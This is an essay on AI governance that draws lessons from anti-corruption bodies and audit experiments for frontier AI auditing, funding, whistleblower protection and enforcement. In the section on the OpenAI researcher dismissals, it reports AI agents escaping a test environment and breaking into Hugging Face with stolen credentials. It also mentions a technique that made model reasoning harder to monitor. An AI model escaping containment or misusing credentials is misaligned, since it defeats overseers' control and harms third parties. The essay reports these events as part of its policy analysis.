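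Stronger vetoes can instead cause deadlock. Western Australia requires cross-party support for its commissioner. The opposition blocked the government's candidate, John McKechnie, and the post stayed empty for 15 months. In 2021 the government, which by then had large majorities in both houses, passed a law appointing him by name. An appointment rule needs a way to end such a deadlock, or a government with enough votes may end it by changing the law.

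A regulator that could only accept or reject the AI auditor a developer had chosen would be in much the same position as the Victorian committee. The regulator would do better to make its own choice from a list of qualified firms.

### Auditors hired by developers

AI developers have more control over their auditors than most governments have over an anti-corruption agency, because a developer can negotiate what the audit covers and hire a different firm the following year.

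The White House accord does little to limit this control. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. It could also agree on a narrow audit that left out the main risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited assessors. But the accord's text seems to allow both of her examples.

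The six signatories may fill these gaps themselves, since Mascellino reported that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They know the technology well, but they have the most to gain from lenient rules about who may audit them.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is stricter. For the annual compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make any payment depend on the result. In its report, the auditor would have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. These rules would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor could still hope to be hired again.

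The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, the licensed assessors of the largest developers, to regulations. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write them. The regulations would have to require IVOs to report where their money comes from and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the industry, and it would lose the licence if a material change compromised that independence. Subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict rules.

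It is hard to see how an IVO could be financially independent of the industry when developers would be its customers. Only a few companies are likely to fall into the top tier, so an IVO might get half its income from one of them. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on IVOs' independence and recommend ways to strengthen it.

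### State schemes for private verification

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an IVO, whereas state schemes have tried to attract developers with legal benefits. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes two of them. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed this session. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 setting up a multi-year pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

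Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of licensed private regulators, and Dean Ball, who favours a similar system of "private governance", have argued for such schemes. Supporters usually argue that legislators and government agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, they say, and competition would push them to improve their standards.

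Whether competition does this depends on what the customer wants. A hospital choosing between AI products might prefer the strictest certificate, because it wants to know which product is safe. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits has a reason to prefer the easiest certificate that a court will accept. That reason gets stronger as the legal benefit grows, so SB 813's full shield would have carried more risk than Connecticut's partial one. Connecticut's limit of five IVOs makes the market easier to supervise, but five is still enough for developers to look for a lenient one.

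Nguyen and colleagues consider the "issuer-pays" model of credit rating the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that graded them, and a bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could try another. The agencies gave their highest grades to many bonds that later collapsed. They also made honest mistakes about how many borrowers would default at once, so better payment rules alone would not have prevented the crisis.

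### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body that would let the industry pay for oversight without each company hiring its own examiner. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency.

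Under the proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proven itself. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

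The body would avoid the main weakness of credit ratings, because a developer that disliked its findings could not take its business to a competitor. But the industry would still pay for it and could press for easier tests. FINRA deals with this by requiring governors who represent the public to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues worry that this protection can weaken as the public governors acquire conflicts of interest.

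They would therefore separate the money by use. Only neutral funders from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each company would sign one agreement committing it to several years of funding and to giving access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This division is sensible because a company can do less damage by paying for computers that everyone uses than by paying the people who decide what counts as passing.

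METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses their models free of charge. A developer can still put pressure on METR by withdrawing access, so the no-payment rule only partly protects its independence.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Factories had always chosen and paid these firms themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try different rules over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting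 Firms* (2013).

The sample consisted of 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Three things changed for the selected factories:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards. These were called back-checks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate also earned more.

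Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The same audit firms behaved differently under the two sets of rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

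The factories also polluted less once the regulator was receiving accurate reports. Their emissions fell modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. This result matters most for AI oversight because audits are meant to make developers behave more safely.

The experiment has two main limitations as a guide to AI audits. First, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we don't know how much each one contributed. Second, engineers can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but only parts of an AI audit can be checked this way. A second auditor could rerun a test or look for records showing that the developer ran it, but could not settle a matter of judgement, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Back-checks are therefore better suited to finding out whether a developer kept its safety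 commitments than whether those commitments were good enough. The extra assessments that the Under Secretary could order under the FRONTIER Act could serve as back-checks, because one permitted purpose is to reproduce or validate an earlier finding.

### A worked example

An invented example shows why assignment and back-checks could change an auditor's behaviour. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $2 million a year, and the firm expects to keep the contract for another four years. The firm finds a serious problem just before an important release. If it reports the problem, there is a 50% chance that the developer will replace it. The expected cost of honesty is:

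50% × 4 years × $2 million = $4 million

If the firm gives the developer a clean report instead, there is a 5% chance that someone will discover the truth, in which case the firm pays a $10 million penalty. The expected cost of the false report is:

5% × $10 million = $0.5 million

A firm that cared only about money would lie, because honesty costs it $3.5 million more.

Now suppose that a public body assigns the auditors and the developer has no say in the audit firm's future work, so an adverse report costs the firm nothing. Suppose the body also back-checks 20% of audits and detects every false report it checks. If we ignore other ways of being caught, the expected penalty rises to $2 million. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

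| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest adverse report | Expected cost of a false clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, 5% chance of detection | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer chooses, 20% back-checks | $4 million | $2 million |
| Public body assigns, 5% chance of detection | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Public body assigns, 20% back-checks | $0 | $2 million |

In this example, back-checks alone are not enough. If the developer kept control of the contract, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40%, or the penalty would have to exceed $80 million if the chance stayed at the original 5%. Assignment alone makes honesty the cheaper choice, but only by $0.5 million, which a promise of consulting work or a well-paid job could easily outweigh. Adding back-checks makes the arrangement more robust.

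Real auditors also care about their reputations and telling the truth, so many would report the problem even under the first arrangement. But the penalty might be smaller than in the example. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A negligent IVO could still lose its licence, but it would not have to pay the victims. This immunity might persuade more firms to enter a risky new market, but it would weaken one of their main financial reasons to be careful.

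Assigning auditors would be harder for AI developers than for factories. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some would have to decline some assignments because of conflicts of interest. Moving auditors between developers would also give each audit firm access to the secrets of several competing developers. Picking a qualified firm at random every few years would reduce this exposure, and the developer would still not choose its own auditor.

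### Who should pay

The cost of good oversight should not be a serious obstacle, but deciding who would control the money is harder. Dedicated teams at the six companies that signed the accord would need 90 to 120 supervisors, who would cost $45 million to $60 million a year if we assume $500,000 for each person. If the companies split this equally, each would pay at most $10 million, about 0.3% of the roughly $3.3 billion a year that a developer must spend on AI development to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

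A compulsory levy on developers has the strongest case. The law would set each company's contribution, perhaps based on its AI spending, and a public body would use the money to hire and assign auditors. The bill already contains a small levy in the form of fees that large developers would pay to cover the cost of running the register of developers. The main objection is that politicians could divert the money or refuse to release it, as they can with an anti-corruption agency's budget. An agency that depends on six companies for its income may also become reluctant to impose restrictions that would shrink one of them.

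Companies could create a pooled fund much sooner, because it needs no legislation. But membership would be voluntary, so if one of six equal contributors withdrew in protest at a finding, the fund would lose a sixth of its income. The threat alone might make the evaluators more cautious. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that industry-funded bodies tend towards consensus. His example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund. He credits it with a useful database of AI incidents but thinks it avoids rigorous work that would make its funders uncomfortable.

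Public money frees the watchdog from financial dependence on the industry but makes it dependent on the government. Wallsten notes that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was dismantled and repurposed in less than two years. Taxpayers may also reasonably ask why they should pay to check some of the world's richest companies. If a government funded the work directly, it could at least adopt the New South Wales rule and give a legislative committee its reasons for any funding cut.

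An endowment gives an overseer money that nobody can later take back. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. But Meta is the board's only funder, and the board will need a new donation if the money runs out. Wallsten prefers several sources of funding with legal protections on each.

Endowments are also expensive. Wallsten proposes one for a research institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. At an annual payout of 4%, that would require an endowment of $300 million. At the same rate, an endowment for the 90 to 120 supervisors would need between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. And an endowed body that did poor work would be hard to discipline, because nobody could cut its budget.

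AI Frontiers advocates mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to IVOs. Developers would have to insure against harm caused by their models, and insurers would assess the risk before setting a premium. An insurer that understated the risk to win a customer could lose its own capital when a model caused damage, whereas an auditor hired by the developer might lose little. Insurers would also have a reason to charge companies with better safeguards less.

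Oversight by insurers works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large, because insurers can learn from past claims. They have no such record for an AI catastrophe. Developers would also still choose their insurer, and an insurer eager for business might charge too little and hope that no disaster happened. Most importantly, an insurer's losses usually stop at the policy limit. With a limit of $500 million, the insurer would pay the same for a $500 million accident as for a $50 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeded the limit. An insurance requirement could discourage carelessness about ordinary damage, but the most extreme risks would still need an overseer whose work did not depend on pricing them.

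## Protection for informants, whistleblowers and investigators

An overseer with the power to demand documents still has to know which ones to demand. Anti-corruption agencies rely on reports from people who witnessed a bribe or refused to pay one. AI auditors will need similar reports from developers' employees, because a company's records may not show that a manager cut a safety test short.

### How Hong Kong protects informants

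Most of the ICAC's investigations begin with a report from the public. Reports from people who give their names are the most useful, because investigators can go back to them with questions and some will later testify. The share of complainants who give their names has doubled since 1974. It was over 70% in 2017, according to Leung, and about the same in 2025. Nearly 80% of people in the ICAC's 2017 survey said they were willing to report corruption, yet almost three in ten complainants still prefer to stay anonymous.

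Section 30A of Hong Kong's Prevention of Bribery Ordinance is one of two sections that protect informants. Under it, no witness in a later court case has to reveal an informant's name or address, and the judge must conceal any passage in the documents used as evidence that identifies the informant. The judge can lift this protection if the informant lied, or if the court cannot do justice between the parties without the informant's name.

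Section 30 keeps the investigation secret. Anyone who knows about it and tells the suspect or anyone else that he is under investigation risks a year in prison. This makes it harder for the suspect to destroy records or work out who complained, and it protects his reputation if the complaint is false. The ban ends when the ICAC arrests him or takes another step that he would notice, such as searching his home. People may also disclose the investigation to reveal serious misconduct by the ICAC.

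Secrecy has limits, however. Hiding the clerk's name achieves little if she and the supervisor were the only people who knew about the payments. If she is the only witness, prosecutors will also need her in court, where the supervisor will see her. Hong Kong has a witness protection programme for the most dangerous cases, which can give people new identities.

### Protection for investigators

Suspects can also retaliate against investigators. Without legal immunity, a rich suspect could exhaust an investigator with lawsuits that had no chance of succeeding. Many countries' laws give agency staff this immunity, which the Jakarta Principles recommend, but only for acts done in good faith. The law governing the New South Wales ICAC, for example, protects officers from personal liability for honestly but mistakenly pursuing an innocent person, but not for fabricating evidence.

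Protecting people from physical attacks requires different measures. Chung notes that Article 25(b) of the UN Convention requires countries to criminalize the use of force, threats or intimidation against officials who enforce anti-corruption law. But someone has to enforce that prohibition, and the case of Novel Baswedan in Indonesia shows the risk when an investigator's enemies include the police.

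Baswedan was a police officer before he became a leading investigator at Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission. In 2012 he worked on a bribery case against a police general, and officers came to the commission's building to arrest him over a shooting eight years earlier. The president intervened, but the police revived the allegation and arrested Baswedan in 2015. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year.

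On 11 April 2017, two men on a motorcycle threw acid in the face of Novel Baswedan, an investigator at Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, as he walked home from dawn prayers in Jakarta. He lost most of the sight in his left eye. At the time he was investigating the theft of about US$170 million from a national identity card project, in which the speaker of parliament was a suspect. Campaigners called for an independent inquiry, but the police kept control of the investigation and took more than two and a half years to arrest two men, both serving police officers. In July 2020 a court sentenced them to two years and 18 months, and nobody has been convicted of ordering the attack.

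Despite the attack, the speaker received a 15-year sentence in 2018. But other investigators could see that a colleague had been maimed and that his attackers had received shorter sentences than many people convicted of bribery. Baswedan later lost his job in a mass dismissal of the commission's staff.

AI evaluators are much less likely to face violence than lawsuits or the loss of access. The FRONTIER Act's proposed immunity for licensed assessors would mainly protect them from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe. They would also need protection from developers who sue them over honest but critical reports.

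### OpenAI's old exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and some agreements forbade them to mention that the promise existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, even though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

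The following month, current and former OpenAI employees led a public call for AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and with the public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Later that month, after employees had warned that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its latest model, five senators wrote to Altman to ask what the company was doing to meet its public safety commitments, Whistleblower Network News reported.

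OpenAI replaced the old agreements with a published policy on raising concerns and an anonymous hotline. These are improvements, but the company runs the hotline and can change the policy, so employees must rely on the law for protection that the company cannot withdraw.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains the first American whistleblower rules written for frontier AI developers. The largest developers must give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update those who report each month on what the company is doing in response, and share reports with directors at least every quarter.

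Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel where people can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties.

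| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
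| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief; the employer must justify the treatment | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

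Suppose a safety researcher discovers that her company released a model without finishing a test it had publicly promised to run. She tells a regulator and loses her job. Whether SB 53 protects her depends mainly on where the company made the promise. If the promise was in the company's published safety framework, breaking it is a violation that she can report. Breaking a promise that its chief executive made in an interview would not normally count as a violation.

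She could still argue that the missing test created a specific and substantial danger. This would be difficult, because without the test she may not know whether the model is dangerous. A company also writes its own framework, so it can narrow the range of protected reports by moving a promise from the framework to a blog post. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which would help her if the company had claimed that the test was complete.

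EU law would probably protect her better. Skipping an important test could breach the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if no published framework mentioned the test. She could also go public if officials failed to act in time or if the danger to the public was imminent. But EU protection may be of little practical use to a researcher who works in San Francisco.

The federal whistleblower bill would offer the strongest remedies, and employers could not make staff sign away their rights under it. An employee would still face the same difficulty as in California, however, because no federal law now requires developers to keep their safety commitments. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, breaking a published framework would become a violation that she could report under the whistleblower bill.

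None of the three would clearly protect her if she took her concern to a private evaluator such as METR. That gap became important in the autumn of 2026.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days of access, and that critics thought METR needed more time. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published its report in late August.

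On 1 September the technology publication The Information described a technique that reportedly improved the performance of OpenAI's new Astra model but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called in Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on the encrypted app Signal. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI reportedly found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, in which messages were set to disappear. News that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers broke on 1 October.

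OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, as Forlini notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

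The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source for The Information and said that the article had undermined their own efforts to limit models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. They also deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Their individual accounts differ:

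- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was under way.
- Wang says the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed her access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
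- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning visible. He says senior leaders supported this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The dispute over METR may come down to what Korbak was allowed to share. He could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it more than OpenAI allowed, or OpenAI could have used a vague rule to remove someone who was too helpful to an outside investigator. Written instructions on what he could share would make it much easier to tell which happened. The disappearing messages look suspicious to a security team, but many people use them routinely, and the deleted messages may have contained evidence that would have cleared him.

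The public evidence is too limited to show either that the three leaked anything or that OpenAI retaliated against them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI itself investigated the alleged breach, judged it and chose the punishment. A similar arrangement made people distrust the Hong Kong police's own Anti-Corruption Office. An outside body could have examined the messages in confidence and told employees whether the dismissals were justified.

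The dismissals can deter other employees whichever side is right about them. Staff interviews like those METR held at Anthropic are useful only if employees feel free to volunteer awkward information, and an employee who doesn't know why Korbak was dismissed will probably say as little as possible. But according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the pace of frontier AI, which suggests that open disagreement had been fairly safe until the dismissals.

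The law would probably not have helped. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, pointed out that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. This is reasonable when the employee picks the organisation, but less convincing when the company has invited in an evaluator, because it has already agreed that the evaluator should learn about its safety problems. A law could protect honest answers to an appointed auditor's questions without protecting leaks to anyone else.

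Twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Their letter, which cites the New York Times, says two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If so, the employees' warning reached the right people internally, but they did not act on it because of commercial pressure.

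### Legal demands on outside critics

Commercial pressure can also reach critics who have never worked for a developer. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits during its court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop its conversion into a more conventional company. One subpoena went to Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53, and a sheriff's deputy delivered another to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI demanded messages about the bill as well as about Musk.

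Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while the bill was still under negotiation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had chosen to enter the case by filing a brief, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its opponents and whether Musk was coordinating them. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments, as Fortune (2025) reported, but Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

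Questions about Musk's role were a legitimate part of the lawsuit. OpenAI had a less obvious reason to demand a small charity's private messages about a state safety bill. Even a justified demand is a serious burden for a group of three people, who may have to pay a lawyer and search years of correspondence. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, said that insurers later declined to cover his organisation because of the dispute. Even if nobody intended these effects, they can discourage other small groups from criticising a company that can afford a long lawsuit.

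### Leaks and false complaints

Companies worry that whistleblower protection will give employees an excuse to leak secrets. OpenAI had particular reason to worry in 2026 because, according to the Free Press Journal, one of its engineers had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. An employee who reveals how a model works could help a competitor or a foreign government, even while sincerely believing the disclosure improves safety.

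The best approach is to control who receives the information. SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general but not a post on social media, and an official can read a secret document without publishing it. A 2016 federal law on trade secrets already gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity doesn't cover a researcher who reports a broken promise that violates no law, so Congress would need to extend it to reports of broken safety commitments.

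A trusted official channel should also reduce leaks, because employees who expect a regulator to act have less reason to go to a journalist. This depends on the regulator having the staff and powers to follow up. California's attorney general, who receives reports under SB 53, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, so his office at least has the means to check those reports.

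Some complaints will be false because of honest mistakes or grudges. Hong Kong makes it a crime to knowingly give the ICAC a false report, punishable by up to a year in prison. SB 53 and the EU directive protect people only if they had reasonable grounds for what they reported. Requiring complainants to be right would go too far, since an engineer who sees one suspicious test result usually cannot check the rest. Many false claims about AI testing should also be quick to disprove, because a company that ran the test can produce the records.

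Informants are harder to keep anonymous in an AI company than in a city. If only five people worked on a test and a regulator asks about it the day after receiving a complaint, the company can narrow its search for the complainant to those five. Regular inspections can help conceal that there was a complaint. An auditor who routinely asks for the records of 20 tests can include the suspicious one, and the company will not know whether anyone complained.

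## From a finding to a consequence

Informants and documents can give an overseer a strong case, but someone else has to act on it. The ICAC relies on government lawyers to prosecute and on courts to convict. An AI auditor who discovers a broken promise relies on the developer to fix the problem, or on regulators, customers and voters to apply pressure.

### How a Hong Kong case reaches court

The case of Donald Tsang, Hong Kong's Chief Executive until 2012, went through every stage. In early 2012 newspapers reported that he had accepted hospitality from tycoons and planned to retire to a luxury flat in Shenzhen. The ICAC investigated and found that a businessman had paid more than HK$3 million to refurbish the flat. The businessman was a major shareholder in a radio company whose licence applications had come before Tsang's cabinet.

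The ICAC could not prosecute Tsang for bribery on its own. The Secretary for Justice, who heads the Department of Justice, must consent to any bribery prosecution. In practice, according to Chung, the ICAC asks the department for advice before every prosecution. The department's lawyers decide whether to prosecute, which charges to bring and in which court. Tsang faced two charges of misconduct in public office from October 2015, and prosecutors added a bribery charge a year later.

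In February 2017 a jury convicted Tsang of one count of misconduct, acquitted him of the other and could not agree on the bribery charge. A second jury could not agree on it either, and prosecutors did not pursue it further. In June 2019 Hong Kong's highest court quashed the remaining conviction because the trial judge had given the jury inadequate directions. Tsang had already served his sentence.

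Seven years of work thus ended without a lasting conviction, but the case shows why Hong Kong separates investigation from prosecution. Investigators who have pursued someone for three years may be too convinced of his guilt to notice gaps in the evidence. A lawyer who took no part in the investigation is more likely to see them. Chung describes the ICAC, the prosecutors and the courts as checks on one another. The separation also helps the ICAC answer accusations of persecution, because another institution has to agree that there is a case.

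The drawback is that one official, the Secretary for Justice, can stop a case, and that official belongs to the Chief Executive's government. In December 2018 the Department of Justice announced that it had too little evidence to prosecute Leung Chun-ying, by then a former Chief Executive, over the business payments that the ICAC was investigating in 2016. The Secretary, Teresa Cheng, had not sought an outside lawyer's opinion, and the city's Bar Association asked why. The decision may well have been correct, but an independent opinion would have made it easier to trust.

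Even if a case never reaches court, the ICAC can send a report on an official's misconduct to their department, which may then discipline them. AI oversight could use a similar intermediate step, since many broken safety commitments will warrant a response but not a lawsuit.

### Ukraine's specialised prosecutor and court

In some countries, many cases have stalled. Sierra Leone's anti-corruption commission originally had to pass its files to the attorney general, a government minister who could choose not to act on them. A 2008 law let the commission prosecute its own cases. This removed the obstacle, but it also removed a second opinion on whether to prosecute, and it could not speed up the courts.

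Ukraine kept the stages separate and tried to make each independent. Its National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), which began work in 2015, investigates senior officials. A specialised anti-corruption prosecutor's office supervises those investigations and takes the cases to court. At first the cases went to ordinary courts, and by 2019 only a few dozen of roughly 200 had ended in a verdict. Some judges were overloaded, and others may have been reluctant to help a bureau that also investigated judges.

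The High Anti-Corruption Court opened in September 2019 to hear only these cases. A panel of six foreign experts helped vet the 113 candidates, and 42 dropped out because of its objections. In its first five years the court issued around 200 verdicts, most of them convictions. The comparison with the earlier period is rough, because many investigations had taken years to mature and plea bargains made up a growing share of the later convictions. Even so, the difference is large, and most of the investigators and laws were the same.

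The prosecutor's office was a weak point for a time. In 2018 NABU released recordings from a device hidden in the office of the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Nazar Kholodnytsky, in which he appeared to help people under investigation. He denied wrongdoing, received a reprimand and stayed in his post until 2020. Each specialised body adds a place where a case can stop, so careful appointments matter in all of them. The system's success also made it a target, and in 2025 the government tried to take control of NABU and the specialised prosecutors.

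The proposed FRONTIER Act contains a similar chain. An IVO, the licensed assessor of a very large developer, could refer violations to the federal Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had opted in, any of whom could sue even if the others declined. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file its own case and settle it cheaply.

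Prosecutors also need staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the earlier draft of the bill would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### Publicity as a sanction

Agencies that cannot prosecute can still publish what they find. In July 2013 the New South Wales ICAC reported that Eddie Obeid, a former minister, and Ian Macdonald, the mining minister at the time of the events, had acted corruptly over a coal exploration licence that covered the Obeid family's farm. The state parliament responded within six months with a law cancelling that licence and two others, which removed the main benefit of the corruption. Courts convicted the two men over the licence seven years later, in 2021.

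Public hearings can have even faster effects. In April 2014 the state's premier, Barry O'Farrell, told the commission that he had not received a bottle of wine worth about A$3,000 from a businessman. The commission then produced his handwritten thank-you note, and he resigned. Nobody suggested that he was corrupt, so the case also shows how harsh this sanction can be on people who have committed no crime.

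The effect of publishing a finding depends on whether its audience is able and willing to respond. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian towns that the federal government had chosen by lottery for an audit. When auditors published evidence of corruption before the 2004 elections, mayors were less likely to win re-election. The effect was stronger in towns with a local radio station, where more voters heard the findings.

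AI developers do not face elections. Their customers may care more about price and capability than about a missed safety test, and someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have been a customer. Findings that become public can still embarrass a company in front of its staff, investors and legislators, but the White House accord's four commitments do not include publishing the external auditor's report.

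### Broken and rewritten safety commitments

Several disputes since 2025 have been about whether a developer broke a commitment. In one, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual document describing its safety tests, and published one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking transparency promises it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. No regulator had the authority to decide who was right, so the dispute led to no penalty.

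Developers can also change a commitment before they break it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that pausing while competitors continued would not make anyone safer. The argument has some force, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. The new policy gave outsiders more to examine by committing the company to more public reporting about risks, but it made it harder to identify when the company has to stop.

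OpenAI's case that month was the first prominent dispute under California's SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that this model could not do so, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

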